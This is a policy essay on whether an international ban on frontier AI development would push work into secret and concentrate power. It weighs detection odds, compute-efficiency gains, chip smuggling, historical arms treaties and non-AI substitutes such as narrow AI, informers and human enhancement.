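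The main flaw of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was that the recognised nuclear powers could go on designing better weapons. A worldwide AI ban could avoid this flaw by binding every state, so that the leaders also had to stop developing new systems. Their existing advantage would also be less decisive than that of the nuclear powers, since open-weight models already give other countries a good part of what the leaders have. The ban would be much more like the treaty if the leading states kept an exemption for military research, or if they promised to share advanced AI later without naming a date.

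Safety research could create a similar divide. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports building the ability to restrain AI, but one of his main worries is that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development. The problem is greatest when a regime tries to let safety research continue and approve new systems once they are safe enough. Some people would then need to work with more capable AI than anyone else could have, and somebody would have to choose them. Carlsmith thinks this problem is smaller when a single company slows down on its own, because nobody has to supervise its rivals.

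Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, countries such as Brazil or Nigeria would depend heavily on the United States and China to decide when development was safe to resume. If a promise to resume and share the benefits were as vague as Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, such countries would have little reason to expect better treatment than the states without nuclear weapons received.

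## Whether a ban would push development into secret

A country that expects a ban to keep it in second place has a motive to break the ban quietly, and a leader that suspects this has a motive to do the same. Many sceptics therefore expect development to continue in secret, and they think this would put more power in fewer hands than open development would. Their argument has four premises:

1. A ban does not remove anyone's wish for an advantage over rivals.
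2. A ban raises the prize for a lone violator, because everyone else has stopped.
3. Some violators would escape detection.
4. Secret projects concentrate power more than open ones do, because secrecy favours states and small loyal teams and removes outside checks.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A government that gives up AI may turn to lawful substitutes, but it still wants the advantage. The other three are true only to a degree, and even if all four hold, the case against a ban also depends on how likely a secret project is to succeed. Suppose open development would add 25 points of concentration, as in the earlier invented example, and a successful secret project would add 60. Leaving aside the power of the enforcers, a ban would still reduce concentration on average if the chance of a successful secret project stayed below 25/60, or about 42 per cent.

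### What a lone violator can expect

An invented example shows how a ban changes the incentives. Five equal rivals develop AI in the open. Success is worth 100, only one of them can have it, and each spends 10 on the effort, so each expects 100/5 − 10 = 10. Then a ban stops four of them while the fifth carries on in secret. The enforcers catch it with probability *q*, in which case it gains nothing from its work and pays a penalty of 50. Its expected gain is:

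*100(1 − q) − 50q − 10*

| Chance of detection | Violator's expected gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −30 |

If a ban catches half of all violators, cheating has a higher expected benefit than racing openly did without the ban, but if it catches four in five, cheating is far too risky to be worthwhile.

The example favors the violator by assuming that a lone project always succeeds unless it is caught. If the project would succeed only half the time, cheating would stop being worthwhile at a detection chance of 0.4. The break-even point would also be 0.4 if success were certain for an undetected project but secrecy raised its cost from 10 to 40. Under the original assumptions, a penalty of 200 would lower the break-even point to 0.3, but there is no obvious way to impose such a penalty on a country with nuclear weapons.

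The gain from breaking a ban also depends on who breaks it. A company makes money from AI by selling it, and it can't openly sell a system that the law forbids. Its employees might also report it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about bans within a single country, because outlawing something and making a serious effort to enforce the law usually deters a lot of people. But a government that secretly develops AI can use it to break into foreign networks or design weapons without selling anything. The second premise is therefore much stronger for governments than for companies.

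### When fear makes restraint stable

The invented example leaves out the risk that the violator's own AI kills everyone, including the violator. Carlsmith includes this risk in a game between two countries. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if the rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10 per cent.

Carlsmith does not put numbers on the outcomes in which people survive, so suppose that a world order led by your country is worth 100 to you, one led by the rival 40, a shared one 70, and extinction 0. If both countries rush, suppose each has an even chance of finishing first. Your expected results are then:

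| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 63 | 16 |
| You rush | 50 | 33 |

Your best choice is to do whatever the rival does. If it holds back, rushing would lower your result from 63 to 50, because the extra risk of extinction outweighs the extra power. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. It is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

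With these numbers, holding back is the better choice in the stag hunt if a country thinks the chance that its rival is secretly rushing is below about 43 per cent. Inspectors would only have to keep suspicion below that level, not prove that the rival is holding back.

This argument is weak because it depends entirely on fear of extinction. With the other numbers unchanged, a government that put the risk from its own project below 37 per cent would do better to rush while its rival held back. Carlsmith acknowledges that a country whose leaders don't believe in the danger might rush whatever anyone else did. This is a problem for people who want a ban because they fear concentrated power, since a ruler whose engineers could make AI obey him would have little reason to hold back.

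Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask more generally when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state faster but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and loss of control costs both sides *C*. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when:

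*C ≥ k × W × (rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1*

*k* depends on the risk of racing and on how uncertain the technology is. In one case plotted by Roussel and colleagues, *k* is about 5.2 and *W* is 1, so the winner takes everything. Two equal states then need *C* to be at least 5.2 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.6, which means each must think losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

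When one state is ahead, the other is less willing to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused. The leader would then pause if its rival did, however little it feared catastrophe. The laggard would pause only if *C* were about 3.6 or more, because racing against a paused leader would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If *C* is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The laggard would pause at a *C* of about 2.2 if victory were less decisive, with *W* at 0.7, perhaps because the winner could be trusted to share the benefits.

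Roussel and colleagues conclude that states may be closer to having a selfish reason for a moratorium than most people assume, though they see limited room for a moratorium at present. They cite polls, open letters and government summits as signs that fear of losing control is growing. Most of these come from democracies in 2023 and 2024, and they are poor evidence of the beliefs of people who would order a secret project. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

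The model also fits a pause better than a ban. A state that pauses can still win later, once development is safer, and this is part of what makes restraint attractive. Under a ban with no end date, the leading state would be giving up a likely victory instead of delaying it, so the model gives less reason to expect it to comply.

### How better methods erode a limit on compute

A secret project would probably have far less compute than the leading laboratories had before the ban. That might not hold it back for long, because better methods keep lowering the amount it needs. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed halves about every eight months. A project with a tenth of the leader's compute needs a tenfold improvement, which takes 3.3 halvings:

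*3.3 × 8 months ≈ 27 months*

After 27 months, the project would match the best systems that existed when the ban began, provided everyone else had stopped. A project with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about 53 months.

The eight-month figure is uncertain, and it comes from models released before 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the underlying estimate at 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The tenfold improvement could therefore take from 15 months to about four years.

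Several newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the gain at about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of ability, and its main method gives sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models from 2023 to 2025 and finds 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on the averaging method.

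| Estimate | Yearly gain | Catch-up time with a tenth of the compute | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2.8× | 27 months | 53 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 25 months | 50 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 15 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 12 months | 24 months |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16× | 10 months | 20 months |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60× | 7 months | 13 months |

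The fastest estimates of progress probably exaggerate what a secret project could do, partly because some of the measured gain comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI notes that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not produce new ones. A violator could use it to catch up with the best models built before the ban but not to surpass them, and the main advantage would come from surpassing them.

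Progress would probably slow under a ban. Fewer people would work on new methods, and those who did could not publish or compare notes. They would also have less compute for experiments. A review reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. Some methods also help more at larger scales. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a decade of better methods may have made very small training runs only about 20 times as efficient, compared with a standard estimate of 22,000 times. A serious secret project would train at a much larger scale than that, so it would lose less of the gain, though presumably still some.

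*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats progress as proportional to the growth of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Nobody has tested whether this relationship would hold if most research stopped. If methods improved at a third of their former speed, every duration in the table would triple, and 27 months would become almost seven years.

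AI that does AI research could make secret development easier. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A violator that already had a model capable of AI research could therefore make progress with little hardware. This is a strong reason for any ban to start before such models exist.

Faster progress also shortens the time a violator has to stay hidden. Suppose enforcers have a 5 per cent chance of finding a secret project in any given month. Their chance of finding it is 75 per cent over 27 months, 46 per cent over 12 months and 30 per cent over 7 months. In the invented example with a penalty of 50, the violator's expected gain would be about −22, 21 and 45 respectively. With the same inspectors, a ban could therefore deter cheating if methods improve threefold a year but make it worthwhile if they improve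 tenfold.

Enforcers could respond by lowering the legal limit. To stay equally strict, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁴ after two years if methods improve threefold a year, or to 10²³ if they improve tenfold a year. A limit of 10²³ would bring many more computers under supervision. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts research for this reason. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining a pause for at least a few years, but that algorithmic progress might make a pause lasting decades unworkable.

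### What happened after four earlier bans

Alcohol prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, is the usual example of a ban that failed. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated its effect in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991). Because illegal sellers kept no public accounts, they inferred consumption from deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness and admissions to mental hospitals. They found that consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose over the next several years to about 60 or 70 per cent, so the ban still prevented roughly a third of drinking in the longer run. The remaining trade continued illegally, and some of the profits made gangsters rich enough to bribe police and politicians.

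China's ban on cryptocurrency mining also stopped some mining and pushed some into secret. Miners earn bitcoin by running specialised computers, and in May 2021 China had about 44 per cent of the world's mining capacity, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The authorities then began closing mines. China's recorded share fell to zero in July and August, but jumped to 22 per cent in September. So many new mines could hardly have opened in a month, so many miners had probably been disguising their location. China had still lost about half its earlier share, much of it to the United States and Kazakhstan. Mining in China has continued despite the ban, and Hashrate Index, an industry data service, estimated the country's share at about 14 per cent in October 2025.

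Italy's ban on ChatGPT was easy to get around. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy until 28 April. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks increased. Casual users may well have given up, which the study could not measure. But this was one country's ban on using a service that kept running elsewhere, so it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI could have built ChatGPT in secret.

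The Soviet biological weapons programme is much closer to what sceptics of an AI ban fear. The Soviet Union helped to draft the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, and then expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded soon after the signing, came to employ more than 30,000 people by most accounts. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted to the programme in 1992.

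The ban on biological weapons still had some success. The United States had renounced them in 1969 and destroyed its stocks, and the convention made that decision legally binding. Few of the other members seem to have cheated, although apartheid South Africa did. The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet case shows what happens when a treaty relies on trust. The secret weapons also brought Moscow no visible gain in power, perhaps because it could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having.

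Bans on drinking and mining are poor guides to a ban on frontier AI because people can drink and mine on a small scale in many places, whereas a frontier training run fills buildings. A still, for example, fits in a cellar. The share of activity that a ban stops also matters less for AI. If a ban on alcohol prevents a third of drinking, it prevents roughly a third of the harm. A ban on AI might stop 99 projects out of 100 and still fail to prevent the concentration of power if the remaining project gave its owner an overwhelming lead.

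### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, which is a partial test of whether a powerful country can keep AI chips away from people who want them. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. A year earlier he had said there was no evidence of this.

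The research institute Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips reached China by the end of 2025, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites a Bloomberg report that operators in western China were building data centres with room for 115,000 restricted processors, and that American officials believed smugglers had already brought in at least that many.

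Prosecutors have brought charges over some of this traffic. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* counts about six American smuggling cases, including one involving $160 million worth of chips and another involving $510 million worth of servers. In August, Taiwan charged a group with smuggling 74 servers. These are allegations, and nobody knows how much of the trade they represent.

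Enforcement of export law relied heavily on Nvidia, which profits from chip sales. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on compliance with that law, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Shipping records show that more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm, in the eight months after Nvidia says it had blocked the firm. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

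However, Chinese developers could get good chips without smuggling them. The US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 less advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. Chinese companies could also rent computers abroad, and they lease about 65 per cent of the data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The US government did not require licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand until November 2026.

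Evidence about smuggling under export controls only partly applies to a ban. China has no duty to enforce American law, and GZERO Media notes that Chinese universities buy restricted chips openly enough for the purchases to appear in public records. If China signed a treaty banning AI development and meant to keep it, Chinese police would be looking for the same chips. If it signed but meant to cheat, it would have little need to smuggle chips because it could use those already in the country. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and might refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres.

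### How easily enforcers could find a secret project

In 2023 Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" without a whistleblower, because computing power is easy to get and has many lawful uses. This argument is weaker today, at least for the largest projects. Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio draws 691 megawatts and has cost $18 billion so far, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. Private researchers estimated its capacity from satellite images of cooling equipment and from permits for gas turbines, and an intelligence agency could presumably do better.

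A smaller project would be harder to find. Analysts usually count AI chips in units of one Nvidia H100, which draws about 1.3 kilowatts including servers and cooling. A project using a tenth of Prometheus's electricity would draw about 69 megawatts, enough for about 53,000 H100s. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with that many, or one with 10,000. The 69-megawatt project, which would match the frozen frontier in one to two years, is therefore roughly the size at which detection becomes doubtful.

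Tracing chips to their owners also puts a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that more work would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be more than enough for a serious project, though it is unlikely that one violator has them all.

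Inspectors can also look for companies that buy more servers than they have room for. Engadget reports that American officials thought Nvidia should have noticed that a Bangkok company was buying far more servers than it had the data-centre capacity to run. Nvidia replied that a start-up may buy equipment before it has somewhere to put it. Under a ban with compulsory records, inspectors would at least visit the buyer to check that explanation.

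Research is harder to observe than chips because satellites can detect little of what a few dozen people do with a modest computer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including some meant to uncover covert projects, but most governments would find the more effective ones intrusive. Barnett is somewhat hopeful because few people can advance the frontier, and colleagues might notice if the best of them disappeared into a government programme, though this would help less if AI could do the research.

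The record of nuclear inspection is fairly encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the stronger systems, including those for the main American–Soviet missile treaties, had no known major failures. The early safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons did much worse. They focused on sites that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Still, every weapons programme they missed was exposed or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

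AI inspectors would have less room for error than nuclear inspectors, who can still dismantle an enrichment plant if they find it late. Barnett explains that nobody can currently prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model, which fits on a few hard drives. In the invented example, a violator who was caught lost the whole prize, but one caught after training had finished might keep most of it, so inspectors would need to detect violations before then.

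The third premise is therefore true, though how often violators would escape detection depends on who they are and how large their projects are. A company trying to build a frontier-scale system in secret would probably fail, but a major power that kept foreign inspectors out of its military bases might well succeed with a project a tenth as large.

### Who could keep the secret

If only a major power can hide a project, secrecy favours an organisation that already has an army and a police force. Among states, it favours those whose journalists cannot publish leaks and whose scientists cannot easily leave. The Soviet Union ran Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme, for well over a decade after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. Democracies can keep such secrets too, at least in wartime. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did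 not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Harry Truman, the vice-president, got a full account only after he became president.

A secret AI project would lack most of the outside checks on an open one. No independent auditor would test the system for hidden loyalties, no rival would release something similar, and legislators could not debate its use because they would not know it existed. The project's members would also be breaking an international agreement, which would give them strong reasons to protect one another and give their leaders a reason to choose staff for loyalty. These conditions would be almost ideal for the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

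However, AI development is not very open even without a ban, so pushing it into secret would change less than it seems. Leading companies already use their best models internally before anyone else can, and Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months. If a race became intense enough, governments would probably take over the leading projects and classify them, and these projects would have far more chips than any covert project could hide. In that case, a ban might result in one small secret project, or none, instead of several large ones.

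A secret AI system is also less useful to its owner. A ruler might use one against foreign rivals for years without revealing that he had it, but he could not secretly replace a million clerks and soldiers with it. That would take data centres too large to hide, and foreign governments would notice that the workers were gone. So even if some people cheated, a ban would make it much harder for rulers and owners to stop depending on other people's work. It would be less effective at stopping a government that wanted a better weapon than its rivals had and was willing to wait for it.

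## Other technologies and methods that could take AI's place

Around 1930 the German army got round the Treaty of Versailles in two ways. It secretly trained tank crews at Kazan in the Soviet Union, although the treaty forbade Germany to have tanks. This was a covert violation, like the later Soviet biological weapons programme. The army also began testing rockets near Berlin. This was an example of substitution, because the treaty did not mention rockets.

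Even skilled inspectors cannot stop people from using a legal substitute for AI. But many substitutes would be harmless, and some would spread power. If a bank cannot buy a better AI system and hires 500 clerks instead, it depends on 500 more people who can strike or resign.

A substitute for advanced AI threatens the balance of power in the same way only to the extent that it also gives its owner cheap, obedient labour that can be copied at will. Copying is the hardest of these properties to reproduce. A company that has trained one AI accountant can run ten thousand of them the next day, whereas each additional human accountant takes as long to train as the first.

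### Warships after 1922

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, with a tonnage ratio of 5:5:3 for the first three. They set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Each cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns. StMU Research Scholars, a university history site, reports that navies soon built their cruisers almost exactly to that size.

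Effort also moved into aircraft carriers. The treaty capped these too, but navies had used most of their battleship allowance and hardly any of their carrier allowance (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022, *The Washington Naval Treaty*). The United States finished two battlecruisers as the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan also converted two large hulls.

The treaty still achieved a good deal. Most of the signatories scrapped large numbers of battleships. According to a U.S. Naval Institute retrospective, historians now generally agree that the naval treaties between the wars improved relations and cut defence spending, though they did not stop naval officers from competing. Governments also partly closed the gap by limiting cruisers in London in 1930, after failing to agree on them at Geneva in 1927. The system collapsed after Japan walked out of further talks in 1936.

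Historians give the treaty some of the credit for the shift. Somogyi and Blanton think its clauses, along with tight budgets, played a significant role in the rise of the carrier. The treaty also stopped the United States from fortifying islands in the western Pacific, so in 1925 the head of the US Navy recommended longer-range submarines, more carrier aviation and 10,000-ton cruisers to make up for the missing bases. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) argues instead that arms control mostly ratifies decisions states have already made. That may be true of the scrapped battleships, which few governments could afford. It is less plausible for the cruisers, because designers in several countries are unlikely to have settled on 10,000 tons without a treaty that named the figure.

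### Rockets after Versailles

The German case is weaker evidence than it seems. Walter Dornberger, who ran the army's rocket group, wrote that the Germans had been looking for a superior weapon that the treaty did not prohibit (Dornberger (1963), in *The German V-2*). *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, likewise says that army officers hoped rockets would help make up for the artillery shortage the treaty had created.

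The historian Michael Neufeld disagrees with part of this. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), he accepts that Versailles greatly hampered the army, which then took an interest in exotic weapons. But he calls it "entrenched mythology" that the treaty's omission of rockets mattered. The dates support him, because most of the work took place when the army could build all the artillery it wanted. Hitler openly repudiated the limits on German arms in 1935, Dornberger's team set the requirements for the V-2 in March 1936, and its large research station at Peenemünde opened in 1937.

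The V-2 was also a poor substitute. Neufeld estimates that it killed about 5,000 people, and that at least 10,000 prisoners died in the programme that produced it. He thinks Germany would have done better to spend the money on aircraft.

Meanwhile, the treaty had removed many ordinary weapons. A 1924 newspaper report, *Disarming Germany*, counted 33,000 guns and 87,000 machine guns destroyed under Allied supervision. Some historians still regard German disarmament as a failure because the country rearmed so quickly in the 1930s. Richard Shuster argues in his history of the inspections (Routledge) that the inspectors did destroy Germany's ability to threaten Europe. Both views can be right, since the inspectors had left years before Hitler began to rearm in earnest.

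### Warheads after SALT I

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement, SALT I, that froze the number of long-range missiles on land and in submarines for five years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and American engineers had learned to fit several to one missile and send each to a different target (MIRV). *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) cites a 1972 White House letter estimating that the 1,710 missiles the United States was permitted amounted to about 5,900 warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974. Over the next decade the two countries added 12,000 warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*, which calls the lack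 of a warhead limit a loophole.

The freeze did stop the Soviet Union from adding land-based missiles. It had been adding some 200 a year, while the United States had added none since 1967 (Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*). A companion treaty barred both countries from defending their whole territory against missiles (National Security Archive).

Kieninger judges that SALT I "spurred the arms race", but the United States had begun testing multiple warheads in 1968, four years before the agreement. In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Michael Krepon attributes them mainly to the growth of Soviet forces and to American plans to aim at Soviet missiles, which required many more warheads.

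Krepon also writes that the agreement left out multiple warheads because hard-liners in both capitals wanted them and arranged the talks to avoid a ban, even though a ban on flight tests could have been monitored. In 1969 Gerard Smith, head of the American arms control agency, had warned his colleagues that leaving a weapon out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The omission was deliberate, since the governments that wrote the agreement had already chosen multiple warheads as a substitute for the weapons it limited.

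An AI ban would face the same pressure. If a defence ministry expects autonomous drones to matter more than large language models, it will readily accept a ban on language models but insist on an exemption for drones.

Of the three cases, only the naval treaty clearly helped cause the shift that followed it, and a shift that would have happened anyway does not count against a ban. In all three, the substitute also did much the same job as what the treaty limited. A heavy cruiser can sink ships, for example, and a missile with three warheads can destroy three targets. AI may be different, because it is not obvious that anything not covered by a broad AI ban could do the same job as a general, obedient machine worker.

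### Narrow AI and ordinary software

The closest legal substitute would probably be narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. Some supporters of restraint recommend it. Carlsmith describes a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre to build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith suspects that this would sacrifice more of AI's benefits than the proposal's advocates hope.

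Narrow AI shares most of what makes advanced AI dangerous, because it is cheap, easy to copy and obedient, but it replaces people in only one task at a time. For example, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company Auterion would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, which let a drone keep following its target after it loses contact with its operator. A person still chooses the target and launches the drone. Training such a system takes a tiny fraction of the 10²⁵ operations at which Sanders and Casar's pause would start to apply.

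Governments can sometimes use ordinary software instead of AI to replace officials who might object. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a simple program to average people's yearly incomes and demand repayment of welfare benefits. Officials had previously checked such cases by hand. The demands were unlawful and reached hundreds of thousands of people. The courts remained a check on the government, and a legal challenge ended the scheme. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

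Suppose a ministry employs 1,000 clerks, and separate narrow AI programs take over nine tenths of their tasks. The 100 clerks who remain can still stop the ministry's work by walking out, and each has more leverage than before. But the minister can select 100 people for loyalty, or pay them extremely well, much more easily than 1,000. Narrow AI would therefore weaken the check that human workers provide without removing it, and what remained of that check would depend mostly on the last few tasks. If those need general judgement, a ban on general systems would keep some people doing them.

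Armies, tax offices and large companies already have narrow AI systems and would be the first to get better ones. A ban might speed this up, because engineers and data centres would lose their current work and many would presumably move to narrow systems, much as half-built battlecruisers were converted into aircraft carriers. This is the most serious form of substitution in the near term, and legislators can limit it only by regulating particular uses, such as autonomous weapons and automated policing.

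### Informers instead of machines

A ruler who cannot automate surveillance can still recruit people to do it. In 1989 East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and, by the usual estimate, 189,000 unofficial informers. The country had about 16.4 million inhabitants, so about one in 59 was an employee or informer. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk has argued that there were only about 110,000 informers, which would make the ratio about one in 80.

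*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, 2021) compared East German counties and found that, long after the Stasi had gone, people in counties that had had more informers trusted one another less and earned less. Such distrust keeps a ruler's opponents from finding one another.

But informers, unlike AI labour, can't be copied. At East Germany's ratio, a country of 100 million would need 1.7 million people to watch the rest, and the state would have to recruit, reward and check each one. It would also need other people to act on their reports. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had plenty of information about the opposition and thousands of armed men in the city, but local officials and commanders let the march go ahead. The government lost control of the country within weeks.

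Governments still use informers widely. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that China may have as many as 15 million, about 1 per cent of its population, and argues that Chinese surveillance depends more on party organisation than on technology. Any government with a disciplined ruling party could build such a network, but a private company could not. An AI ban would give governments little reason to build new networks, because most proposals would let the police keep the facial recognition they have. If a ban did force a ruler to replace cameras with informers, he would need more people to cooperate.

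### Enhancing human intelligence

Some people who want to halt AI also want to make humans more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggest that enhanced people might work out how to build AI safely. Carlsmith lists this among the ways to use the time gained by restraint, but points out that the enhanced researchers may eventually need to work on real AI systems, which would bring back the problem of choosing who may do so.

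Parents can already buy a weak form of enhancement. In fertility treatment, a laboratory creates several embryos, and a company estimates from each one's DNA how intelligent the child is likely to be. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo, in IQ points, is roughly:

*gain = 15 × √v × √½ × m*

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. *v* is the share of the differences in IQ that the DNA score can predict. The factor √½ appears because siblings vary less in their genes than strangers do. *m* is how far the best of several random draws typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for 5 embryos, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20.

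| Share of IQ differences predicted | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 20 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 20% | 5.5 points | 7.3 points | 8.9 points |

These figures are optimistic because the scores predict differences within a family less well than differences between families, and not every embryo leads to a birth. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) put the likely gain at about 2.5 points. The scores have improved since then.

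Even a small rise in the average would make very high IQs much more common. If selection raised the whole distribution by 5 points, a child's chance of exceeding an IQ of 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 260. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that parents were paying up to $50,000 for services that include such predictions, so rich families have access first. Over several generations, this could entrench an upper class, particularly if its members married one another. A state that pays for fertility treatment, as Israel does, could instead offer selection to nearly everyone.

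Stronger methods are at an early stage. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human eggs from skin cells. The technique might one day let parents choose among hundreds of embryos, but the embryos it produced had abnormal chromosomes. The company Preventive has raised $30 million to study editing embryos, with the stated aim of preventing disease. Brain implants such as Neuralink's help paralysed people control computers but do not make healthy people more intelligent.

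Enhanced people would be a very poor replacement for AI as a tool of control. A child born in 2027 will not start work until the late 2040s, nobody can copy her, and she may come to oppose the people who paid for her enhancement. A dictator who raised a thousand brilliant advisers would risk them using their abilities to plot against him. Enhancement could make society more unequal, but the powerful would still depend on human cooperation.

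### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run a copy of it as software. If it worked, it would have the same properties that make AI dangerous to the balance of power. The owner of the hardware could copy one skilled and loyal person a million times. Carl Shulman explored the consequences in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), including the possibility that copies of one person would cooperate far more closely than the members of any human organisation do.

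Unlike a trained model, an emulated person might object on grounds of conscience. An officer in a human army who has doubts can at least hope that others share them and will still be there the next day. But the owner of an emulation could save a copy from a day when the person was willing, restart it whenever doubts appeared, and delete the copies that refused.

Brain emulation remains very far off. In April 2025 the MICrONS Consortium published *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. The raw data came to about 1,600 terabytes. A human brain is around 1.2 million times as large, so mapping it in the same detail would produce roughly 2 billion terabytes. Such a map also leaves out much of how the cells behave and change, so it isn't enough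 for an emulation. The researchers relied on machine learning to trace the cells, so an AI ban that covered such tools would slow this work.

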